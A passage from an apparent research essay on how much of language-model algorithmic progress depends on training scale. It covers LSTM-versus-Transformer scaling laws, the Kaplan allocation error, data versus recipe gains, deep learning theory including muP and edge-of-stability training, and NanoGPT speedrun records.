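where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss for this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at nearly the same rate, and years of refinements mostly gave a fixed advantage. The LSTM improves distinctly more slowly. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

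The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and, according to the fitted curves, about 29 at a loss of 4.3. The second figure requires some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, and the curve implies that an LSTM would need more than ten times that to reach 4.3.

The team checked several ways they might have handicapped the LSTM. A two-layer version did worse than the single-layer one at every size. Dropout, an older training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Transformers trained with SGD improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW, so the choice of optimiser doesn't seem to explain the steeper curve.

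### The Kaplan error

The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to a formula. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 came with a rule for dividing compute between model size and text. Converted to total compute by Gundlach and colleagues, the rule is roughly

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and text should instead grow at about the same rate.

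Kaplan's rule gets worse as the compute budget grows. For 10²² FLOP, it gives a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, while a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and only 140 billion tokens, or about one token for every nine parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the mistake by putting Kaplan's allocation into the Chinchilla formula, without training separate models for this step. With the original Chinchilla constants, their calculation gives a gain from the correction of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a leading run in 2023) and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the gain is about 2.4 for 2023 and 8 at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it still grows with compute, but less steeply.

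Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs at different sizes. If the largest runs had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, researchers would have had little reason to look for the error and would have gained almost nothing by fixing it.

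### Reconstructing eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to estimate how much advances in methods had improved training by 2023, relative to an LSTM. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit among them is in proportion to their logarithms.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
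| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain doesn't grow with compute | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose value grows with compute make up 88% of the total. The whole reconstruction gives a gain of about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.83x in Ho and colleagues' estimate, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The paper suggests that better data selection, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the rest.

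The abstract for the paper's presentation at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a total of 6,930, twice the latest figure. An earlier summary from MIT FutureTech, the research lab behind the paper, extends the curves to a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025 and attributes 91% of the gain to the same two changes, a share that has stayed almost the same across versions. The share is therefore more dependable than the total, and the close match some readers saw between the earlier version and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 looks partly accidental.

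The rate of progress also depends heavily on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper's estimate of the total algorithmic gain is only about 20-fold, which it compares with 32-fold from Moore's law over ten years. On these figures, someone who trained only small models gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier figures to estimate how much training efficiency would have improved if compute had stopped growing. The estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Without that growth, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the remaining gain would have come from switching to the Transformer, so a developer who already used Transformers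 at the start would have gained far less.

### The choice of reference method

When gains grow with compute, the rate of progress depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. They assume that mixture of experts always gives a twofold gain over an ordinary, or dense, Transformer. The efficiency of these models then rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to dense Transformers because it stays at exactly twice theirs.

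Both figures are correct, but they are measured from different baselines. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much more compute a developer would need today if the Transformer had never existed. A developer facing a hardware stop would already have made that saving, so the relevant baseline is the current method. A historical rate measured from an old baseline can therefore be accurate and still give a poor forecast of future savings.

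This doesn't prove that Ho and colleagues' figure is an artefact. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different scales and dates. If newer Transformers had been no better than older ones trained with the same compute, a good statistical fit should have found no progress in that period. But the reader conceded that later models in the data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard for any fit to separate the effects of size and date. Byrnes accepts that later models are much better at equal compute, but disputes how much of that improvement comes from learning methods.

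### Byrnes's estimate for the years since 2018

Byrnes's limit of about 10-fold for learning methods since 2018, leaving out the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, works out at about 30% a year. He builds it from three parts:

- Mixture of experts contributes a factor of about 2, which he raises to 3 to allow for the refinements in DeepSeek-V3.
- Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined contribute less than 1.5 together.
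- He allows another factor of 2 for improvements that the paper didn't cover.

These multiply to about 9. The estimate excludes better data, faster code and methods that let models handle long documents. Byrnes thinks the long-document methods are probably very important, but found no good way to quantify them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, provide an experimental check on Byrnes's limit. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Moving from the recipe of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a 2025 model, raised efficiency by a factor of 3.7. This is well within the limit, although the runs were small and the recipes didn't include everything Byrnes counts.

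Mixture of experts may be the weakest part of Byrnes's estimate. Forethought cites two studies that find larger gains over dense Transformers, one a factor of about 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. Replacing Byrnes's factor of 3 with 7 would raise his total from 9 to 21. If the gain does rise with compute, Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat it as a fixed factor of two. Correcting that error would strengthen their main argument by adding a third major change whose value depends on scale. In the latest version of their paper, they acknowledge that the value of newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale.

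Anson Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that their designs alone could explain a gap that large, since the two networks don't look very different. His estimate therefore seems to hold only if data also improved, the gains grow with scale, or both.

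### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The main weakness of the case is that nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near the scale of a modern language model. Anson Ho points out that an earlier version of the paper used runs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, with LSTMs under 10¹⁷, to draw conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP. The size of the effect might change over that range. Ho suggests repeating the experiments with more compute. Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, gave him the impression that they used small models because they lacked compute.

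According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about eight orders of magnitude more compute than the team used for its largest LSTM, so the LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further than five orders of magnitude. An actual LSTM might stop improving long before reaching that scale, which would make the Transformer's advantage even larger, or someone might find a way of training LSTMs that scales better, which would make it smaller.

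The latest version of the paper tests how much an error in the exponents would matter. Gundlach and colleagues make the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they change the gap without holding any measured loss fixed, the gain ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, though the curves at those extremes no longer match the losses the team measured. In every case, the two main changes account for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The statistical error from fitting the curves is much smaller, at most 0.001 in each exponent.

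Better settings could also change the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, whereas thousands of people have spent years learning how to train Transformers. They acknowledge that an exhaustive search might find "golden" hyperparameters that narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study almost closed that gap with the right settings. In defence of their Transformer results, Gundlach and colleagues note that their exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokeniser. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent was 0.154 with different text and a different tokeniser, so an exponent measured in one setup doesn't necessarily hold in another.

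These are serious reasons to distrust the figure of 3,360, but they cast less doubt on the direction of the effect. The Transformer's advantage grew over the range the team tested, and compute could still have been an important source of measured progress even if that growth didn't continue at exactly the same rate.

### Innovations outside the experiment

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the paper tested 6 innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The commenter, who said that an AI model had written most of the comment, listed methods from the technical reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. These include new ways of balancing work between experts, compressing stored information about earlier tokens, and predicting several tokens at once. The commenter also listed Muon, an optimiser, and credited it with a roughly twofold gain on its own.

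One of the paper's authors replied that many of these methods fall outside its scope, because it was meant to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to mid-2023. The author agreed that Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning are important contributors to later progress. The reply is a fair defence of the paper's account of history, but a count of innovations up to 2023 can't establish that researchers have since run out of scale-invariant savings.

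The criticism that the paper tested too little is weaker for the period it does cover. The team didn't scale each component separately, but they did scale the modern and 2017-style Transformers, which differ in four components, and found exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. If any one of the four had a large benefit that grew with scale, it would probably have shown up in that comparison, unless another component cancelled it out.

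The commenter also cited Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021. Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The commenter found no published algorithm that explained the difference. Byrnes replied that the training text might explain it, because DeepMind's collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. Secret methods or better settings could also explain it. Lists of published innovations don't account for this tenfold difference, which is a reason to treat them all as incomplete.

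### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They allow a factor of about 3 for better datasets, citing a large study that compared web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the older datasets in that study were within a factor of about 3 of each other, but the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

Patel and Han find that data matters more than this suggests. In their experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one gave a 12.0x gain, compared with 3.7x from better model recipes. Changing both gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. That is well short of the 44x that the separate gains would give if they multiplied, although they describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent.

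This is the most direct evidence that savings can continue on a fixed budget. The old and new methods had the same budget, so growth in compute can't explain the 15-fold gain. That gain is much smaller than the roughly 500-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate would give over the same six years. Part of the difference could come from gains that appear only in larger runs, as Patel and Han suggest. They add that model research may have contributed mainly by making large runs possible, by preventing crashes, instability and memory shortages.

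Savings from better data may shrink as training runs grow. Junk in the training text does a lot of harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on the same documents dozens of times. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows until, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can improve training data only so far.

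Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out, and Forethought knows of no study that measures how its efficiency gains change with compute. There are reasons to expect these gains to grow with compute. A model too weak to find any correct answers has nothing to learn from in reinforcement learning, and several studies report that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that better reinforcement learning algorithms made performance climb faster with compute. If these results hold at the largest scales, reasoning models, like the Transformer, needed large runs to show their value.

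### What a freeze at today's scale would stop

If training compute stopped growing, inventions that developers already use would stop gaining value, as in the worked example. But a newly found method would still deliver whatever gain it has at the frozen scale, and the largest runs now use around 10²⁶ FLOP. If someone had first thought of the Transformer in 2023, and the curves of Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP could have gained a factor of several hundred without any further growth in compute.

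Forethought thinks the evidence could raise or lower a forecast of progress during a hardware freeze. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline rates suggest, which is a reason to expect less. But if different methods become worthwhile at each level of compute, the small number of ideas that worked at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how many would work at 10²⁶.

The difference matters for proposals to cap training runs. Forethought gives the example of a proposed international agreement that would limit each run to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal also calls for restricting research into algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year and a fixed limit would soon become ineffective. If much of that decline came from the growth of the runs themselves, a limit would stay effective for longer and the argument for restricting research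 would be weaker.

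## Whether there is a theory of training

No existing theory predicts which changes save compute. Such a theory would make it much easier to estimate how many useful ideas remain at today's scale. Researchers can extrapolate a method's loss after testing it at several sizes, and they can explain some features of training after observing them. But they have to try a new network design, optimiser or text collection to find out whether it reaches a given loss with less compute, and by what factor.

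In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is on its way, but they acknowledge that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. This lack of understanding is weaker evidence than it seems that training is far from its best and that large savings remain.

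### The alchemy debate

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared machine learning to alchemy in a "test of time" award talk at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by alchemy they meant a way of working that produces practical results, and that they didn't intend it as an insult. They wanted the kind of controlled experiments that physicists run to explain a complex system, and weren't asking for more theorems or slower invention. They complained that experimental work had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". One of their examples was batch normalisation, a widely used step that rescales the numbers inside a network, which they said worked amazingly well though they didn't understand it.

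Rahimi and Recht's remarks on optimisers matter most for future savings. They say that designers adjust a network until gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can fit it. The resulting networks suit gradient descent, so a faster optimiser often fails on them. It may reach a low error on the training data sooner but do worse on new data. That failure matters less in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once or a few times. But anyone who tests a new optimiser on an existing network is still using a design chosen because it worked with the old optimiser.

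Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous. In his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They had turned instead to weaker methods that came with proofs.

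Both sides agreed that practice was ahead of theory. LeCun's examples are a good reason to think researchers can keep finding savings without a theory, but we can't tell from them how many savings are left.

### A gain without an explanation

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, provided a well-known example of a useful change that nobody could explain. In each block of a Transformer, a feed-forward layer processes the vector x that represents each token. A standard version computes

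max(0, xW₁)W₂

That is, it multiplies x by a matrix of parameters, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several replacements, including one called SwiGLU:

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so one acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. Swish is a smooth function similar to the standard one that sets negative values to zero. The new layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced its width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters and operations the same. He then trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text.

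| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-off at zero (ReLU) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU, a gate that uses GELU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Changing only the activation function seemed to help slightly in the short runs, but the advantage had gone by the end of the long ones. Every gated version did better than the standard layer, even the one without an activation function. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because results varied by only 0.003 to 0.010 when Shazeer repeated the short runs. He said he had no explanation, and ended the paper by writing, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

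A later comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), found a similar benefit in models with 223 million parameters. GEGLU reduced the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807. Swish made no difference, and two other activation functions, ELU and SELU, raised the loss to 1.942 and 1.967. A programmer can swap in any of these simple functions with a line of code, and researchers learned which ones helped by training models with each one.

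SwiGLU is now standard in language models, but its benefit is modest, a gain of 1.17 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Shazeer's result shows that people can find savings they don't understand. Such savings would be large in total only if there were many more to find and their effects added up.

### The case for a theory

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors propose a theory they call learning mechanics. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's loss, without following each parameter, just as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. One of their practical goals is better performance from a fixed amount of compute and data. They point to five bodies of work as evidence that such a theory is emerging.

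Some of the theory concerns networks simple enough that the equations for their training can be solved exactly. If we remove every nonlinear step from a network, its output is the input multiplied by one matrix after another. Under idealised conditions, the equations show that such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another simplification treats the output as a linear function of the parameters, which is accurate if the parameters hardly move from their starting values. Theorists can then calculate how well the network will do on new data, and the calculations match experiments on such networks.

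A second approach is to study infinitely wide or deep networks, where the behaviour of individual units averages out. Many theorists suspect that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, and that enlarging a network mainly reduces the approximation error while requiring more computation. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, and it would be false if small networks had some general advantage that no larger network could reproduce.

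The third kind of evidence is empirical regularities, above all the scaling laws. Simon and colleagues think such regularity probably has a simple cause, but nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. A formula that fits the data can also be misleading. Kaplan and colleagues gave misleading advice on model size based on such a formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected.

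The remaining evidence comes from work on hyperparameters, which has produced the most useful results, and from signs that networks built in different ways come to behave alike.

According to the paper, there is no general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its data and its parameters, and no adequate theory of the structure of natural data. Researchers have begun to predict scaling exponents from the data, but no method does so reliably in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues also say it is "fundamentally unclear" why some optimisers work better than others, including why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent at training large language models. Theory therefore lacks most of what a forecast of future savings would need. Simon and colleagues expect it to close these gaps within the next decade, and in the meantime hope to explain some basic parts of deep learning.

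### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, training takes more steps than necessary, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the width n, the number of units in each layer, increases.

A unit in the middle of the network receives n inputs, each about 1 in size, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. Designers therefore start with weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps the sum at about 1 however wide the network is.

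The changes made by training don't cancel in the same way. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, in the direction that reduces the loss. For a given training example, this direction depends on the signs of the inputs, so the n small changes all push the sum the same way:

change in the sum ≈ η · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ η · n

With a learning rate η of 0.0001, one step changes the sum by about 0.1 if the width is 1,000. If the width is 10,000, the change is about 1, as large as the sum itself. A network ten times as wide therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate.

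Reducing the learning rate everywhere would make the first layer learn too slowly, because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the width. The last layer instead needs smaller initial weights. If its weights are about 1/√n and training changes each of the n units feeding into it by about 1 in a helpful direction, the effects add up and the output changes by about n · 1/√n = √n, which is too large in a wide network. Starting with weights of about 1/n keeps this change at about 1.

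Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, combines these corrections. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out the version for Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In simplified form, the rules are:

| Layer | Size of the starting weights | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| First | Independent of n | η₀ |
| Middle | About 1/√n | η₀/n |
| Last | About 1/n | η₀/n |

The rules are meant to make every layer learn at a useful speed, however wide the network is. A developer can then find the best η₀ on a narrow network and use it for a wide one. In an experiment with Transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under muP.

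The theory behind muP also shows that infinitely wide networks can behave in only two ways, unless the settings make the numbers explode or prevent learning. Either the units' responses to a given input hardly change during training, so the network can't develop new internal features, or they change enough that it can. Networks need to develop features to do well on most tasks, so the theory implies that muP, which allows this, is the right way to scale the settings with width.

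*Tensor Programs V* claims a "massive speedup" in tuning, which comes from running the trials on a smaller network. A network a tenth as wide has about a hundredth as many parameters in its middle layers. If those layers dominate and both networks train on the same text, a trial run takes about a hundredth of the compute. Testing 50 settings would then take about half the compute of one full-sized run, rather than that of 50.

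Most of this saving is in experiments. muP makes the final run cheaper only if the developer would otherwise have chosen poor settings, which is likely when nobody can afford to test many settings at full size. If hardware stopped improving, muP would still help developers tune new designs cheaply, but reapplying it to a well-tuned design would save nothing more.

The theory doesn't fully explain why muP works so well. It describes infinitely wide networks, but the method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths. Later studies suggest that a few overall properties of the network stabilize quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. Theorists have extended the approach to depth, but they have two competing rules for scaling deep networks, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which matters more.

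### Training at the edge of stability

Another success of the theory concerns the shape of the loss. We can picture the loss as a landscape where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Sharpness is the curvature of this landscape in its most curved direction. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters.

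Suppose that the loss in one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1. When the curvature λ is positive, this means λ must be less than 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. If the curvature is 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. If the curvature is 210, each step increases the distance by 10%, and training in this simple landscape would diverge.

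Real networks behave differently, as Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They computed each gradient step on the full dataset, which removes the randomness of ordinary training. Sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that level. The loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones. When the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through training, sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

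The simple calculation fails because real loss landscapes aren't exactly quadratic. As the oscillations grow, they push the parameters harder towards flatter regions, where the lower sharpness lets the oscillations die down. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved, for a large region of it, why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. A 2025 study described by Simon and colleagues predicted the training path of realistic networks by treating it as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, plus oscillations around that descent.

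This theory is quantitative and agrees closely with experiments, but so far it explains how training behaves more than how to make it cheaper. It shows that the textbook condition for stable training is a poor guide to the best learning rate. A developer who lowered the learning rate to meet that condition would make slower progress and soon violate it again, because sharpness would climb to the new threshold. But the theory doesn't identify a faster optimiser. Nobody has fully extended it to the small random batches and adaptive optimisers used for language models, or explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

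### Critics of the programme

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thought Simon and colleagues made a better case that some theory would exist than that it would be broad or useful. In his view, the field has so far mainly produced more research of the same kind, which explains facts practitioners already knew. Engineers had told him that academic theory wasn't useful for their work on large language models. He named muP as the notable exception, but said people could also have found such rules by experiment or with a toy model.

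He also criticised the programme's limited ambition. Earlier theorists hoped to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data. A well-known result from 2016 showed that ordinary networks can memorise random labels, which contain no general pattern. LawrenceC takes this as proof that any explanation must consider what the network is learning. Learning mechanics mostly aims at overall statistics and doesn't try to uncover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so he doubts that even complete success would make it a theory of deep learning.

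That objection matters for inspecting a network for dangerous behaviour, but less for predicting savings. Loss is an overall statistic, and a theory that correctly predicted it from the network design, optimiser, data and compute would answer most of the question about savings, even if it predicted nothing else. The complaint that theory has produced few useful results is a stronger objection.

One commenter replied that the failure to connect good theory with the largest models suggests that the missing complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC asked why a theory of data would be any more useful, and argued that the learning procedure must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also think that a full theory has to cover both. The commenter's suggestion fits Patel and Han's finding that better data saved more compute than better model recipes between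 2019 and 2025, though their experiment doesn't show whether theory could have predicted which data would help.

A few days later, LawrenceC partly withdrew his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant researcher, but after more reading he realised that it grew out of earlier studies of how signals pass through very wide networks, some by a team at Google Brain. He now saw a research tradition that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. But he still considered it far from established that theory would explain why particular network designs work. In the comments, he called muP the main, or only, concrete application of deep learning theory.

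### Does the lack of a theory mean large savings?

The steam engine, one of LeCun's examples, shows what a theory could add. Engineers improved engines for decades by trial and error. Carnot's work in the nineteenth century then led to a formula for the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 293 kelvin, the limit is about 21%. An engine with an efficiency of 3% could improve sevenfold at most, and one with an efficiency of 18% by less than a fifth. The same limit applied before anyone knew the formula, but engineers couldn't tell how close they were to it.

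Training has no such formula, so nobody can rule out large savings, but this doesn't make them likely. Simon and colleagues say that theorists can measure every parameter and gradient, and that the difficulty comes from the complicated interactions between data, network and optimiser. Those interactions would be just as hard to analyse if today's methods were within 10% of the best possible, so we should expect to lack a theory whether the remaining savings are large or small. The lack of a theory does suggest that current methods aren't exactly optimal, because people who test a limited number of alternatives are unlikely to find the best one, but the remaining gain could be a factor of 1.2 or of 1,000.

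Trial and error can also get close to a limit without anyone knowing where the limit is, especially when many people can run cheap experiments and compare results. Simon and colleagues describe some evidence that fits this. In computer vision, researchers argued for years about whether Transformers were better than convolutional networks, an older design. When they matched the compute, data and training recipe, the two performed similarly. Image generators built on different networks can also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If different designs keep producing the same result, redesigning them further may not help much.

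But these networks all learned by gradient descent from similar data, so they may share a limit that another way of learning could avoid. The agreement also has exceptions. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs fell further behind Transformers as compute increased. If researchers had compared only LSTMs, they might have found many designs with similar performance, concluded that these were close to the best possible, and missed the large saving from switching to Transformers.

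Rahimi and Recht's point about optimisers explains how this could happen again. If designers choose networks that suit the current optimiser, and then choose optimisers that suit those networks, they could end up with a combination that no single change improves, even though a different network with a different optimiser might be much better. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that components work best in the systems they belong to makes this more plausible. In that case, small refinements would soon run out after a hardware stop, and further large savings would depend on changing several things at once. Such experiments are harder because a new combination may perform badly until someone has tuned it, and no theory predicts which combinations are worth tuning.

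### What a theory would have to predict

To estimate the remaining savings, a theory would first have to predict a method's scaling law, most importantly its exponent, before anyone had trained with the method. According to Simon and colleagues, most researchers believe that the data largely determine the exponent, though the network design and optimiser may play a part. If the data alone set it, a better design or optimiser could lower the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, but couldn't make the loss fall faster with compute. That could still be valuable. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern Transformer, reducing the reducible loss by 10% is equivalent to training with about 3 times as much compute.

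If designs can change the exponent, much larger savings are possible. Suppose the best possible method is no better than a modern Transformer at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but has a higher exponent, α. At 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest runs, its efficiency gain would be (10⁹)^(1 − 0.093/α).

| Best possible exponent | Efficiency gain at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.093 | 1 |
| 0.100 | 4 |
| 0.110 | 25 |
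| 0.120 | 106 |

This example assumes that the same power laws hold over nine orders of magnitude, which nobody has tested. A theory would need to predict the exponent precisely, because an error of 0.01 in it changes the answer several-fold.

An accurate theory of existing training methods would still not establish the maximum possible saving. It could identify a better method, which would prove that at least that much saving remained, but a maximum would have to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists could easily get the maximum wrong by analysing too narrow a class of methods. For example, the theory of networks whose parameters hardly move during training predicts the performance of those networks well, but they can't develop new features, so the theory often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need. Treating its predictions as the minimum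 data requirement for all networks would set that minimum too high.

For some parts of training, theory can already give a rough limit. Large batches let a developer finish in fewer steps, but they require more computation in total. Simon and colleagues cite a simple model of this trade-off from 2018, which has the form

(S/S_min − 1) · (D/D_min − 1) = 1

At the balanced point between saving steps and saving examples, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps needed to reach the same loss and processes twice the minimum number of examples. If this model of training is right, a developer at that point could cut compute by at most half by using smaller batches, however long the run took. Nobody has a comparable limit for network design, optimisers or data.

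A theory could be useful well before it reached such a limit. Researchers could test it by predicting how much each of a set of untested changes would improve efficiency at a particular scale, then training the models. If the predictions were right, developers could search through thousands of ideas by calculation and train only the best. The gains they confirmed would set a minimum for the remaining savings.

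## Whether savings found on small models hold on large ones

Researchers can't afford to try every idea in a full-sized training run. They test ideas on small models and hope that the savings carry over, but they have no theory for predicting which ones will. The best public record of savings found in small tests is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that supplied many of nanochat's improvements. Comparisons of optimisers at several model sizes give some idea of how much of a saving remains on larger models.

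### A contest on fixed hardware

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is the public code repository for a contest to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change the network, the optimiser and the code, but must use the same stream of tokens. Results vary slightly from run to run, so anyone claiming a record must repeat the run enough times to show that its average loss meets the target. The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

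| Date | Record | A change that contributed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and rotary position signals |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | The Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | Limits on which earlier tokens each token looks at |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | A mix of long and short attention windows |
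| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Batches that draw on more documents |
| March 2026 | 86 s | A lookup table for pairs of tokens |
| June 2026 | 79.7 s | A learned correction to the output of attention |

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. In June, Wang (2026) gave the record as 79.7 seconds and reported that a group called Recursive claimed 77.34 seconds.

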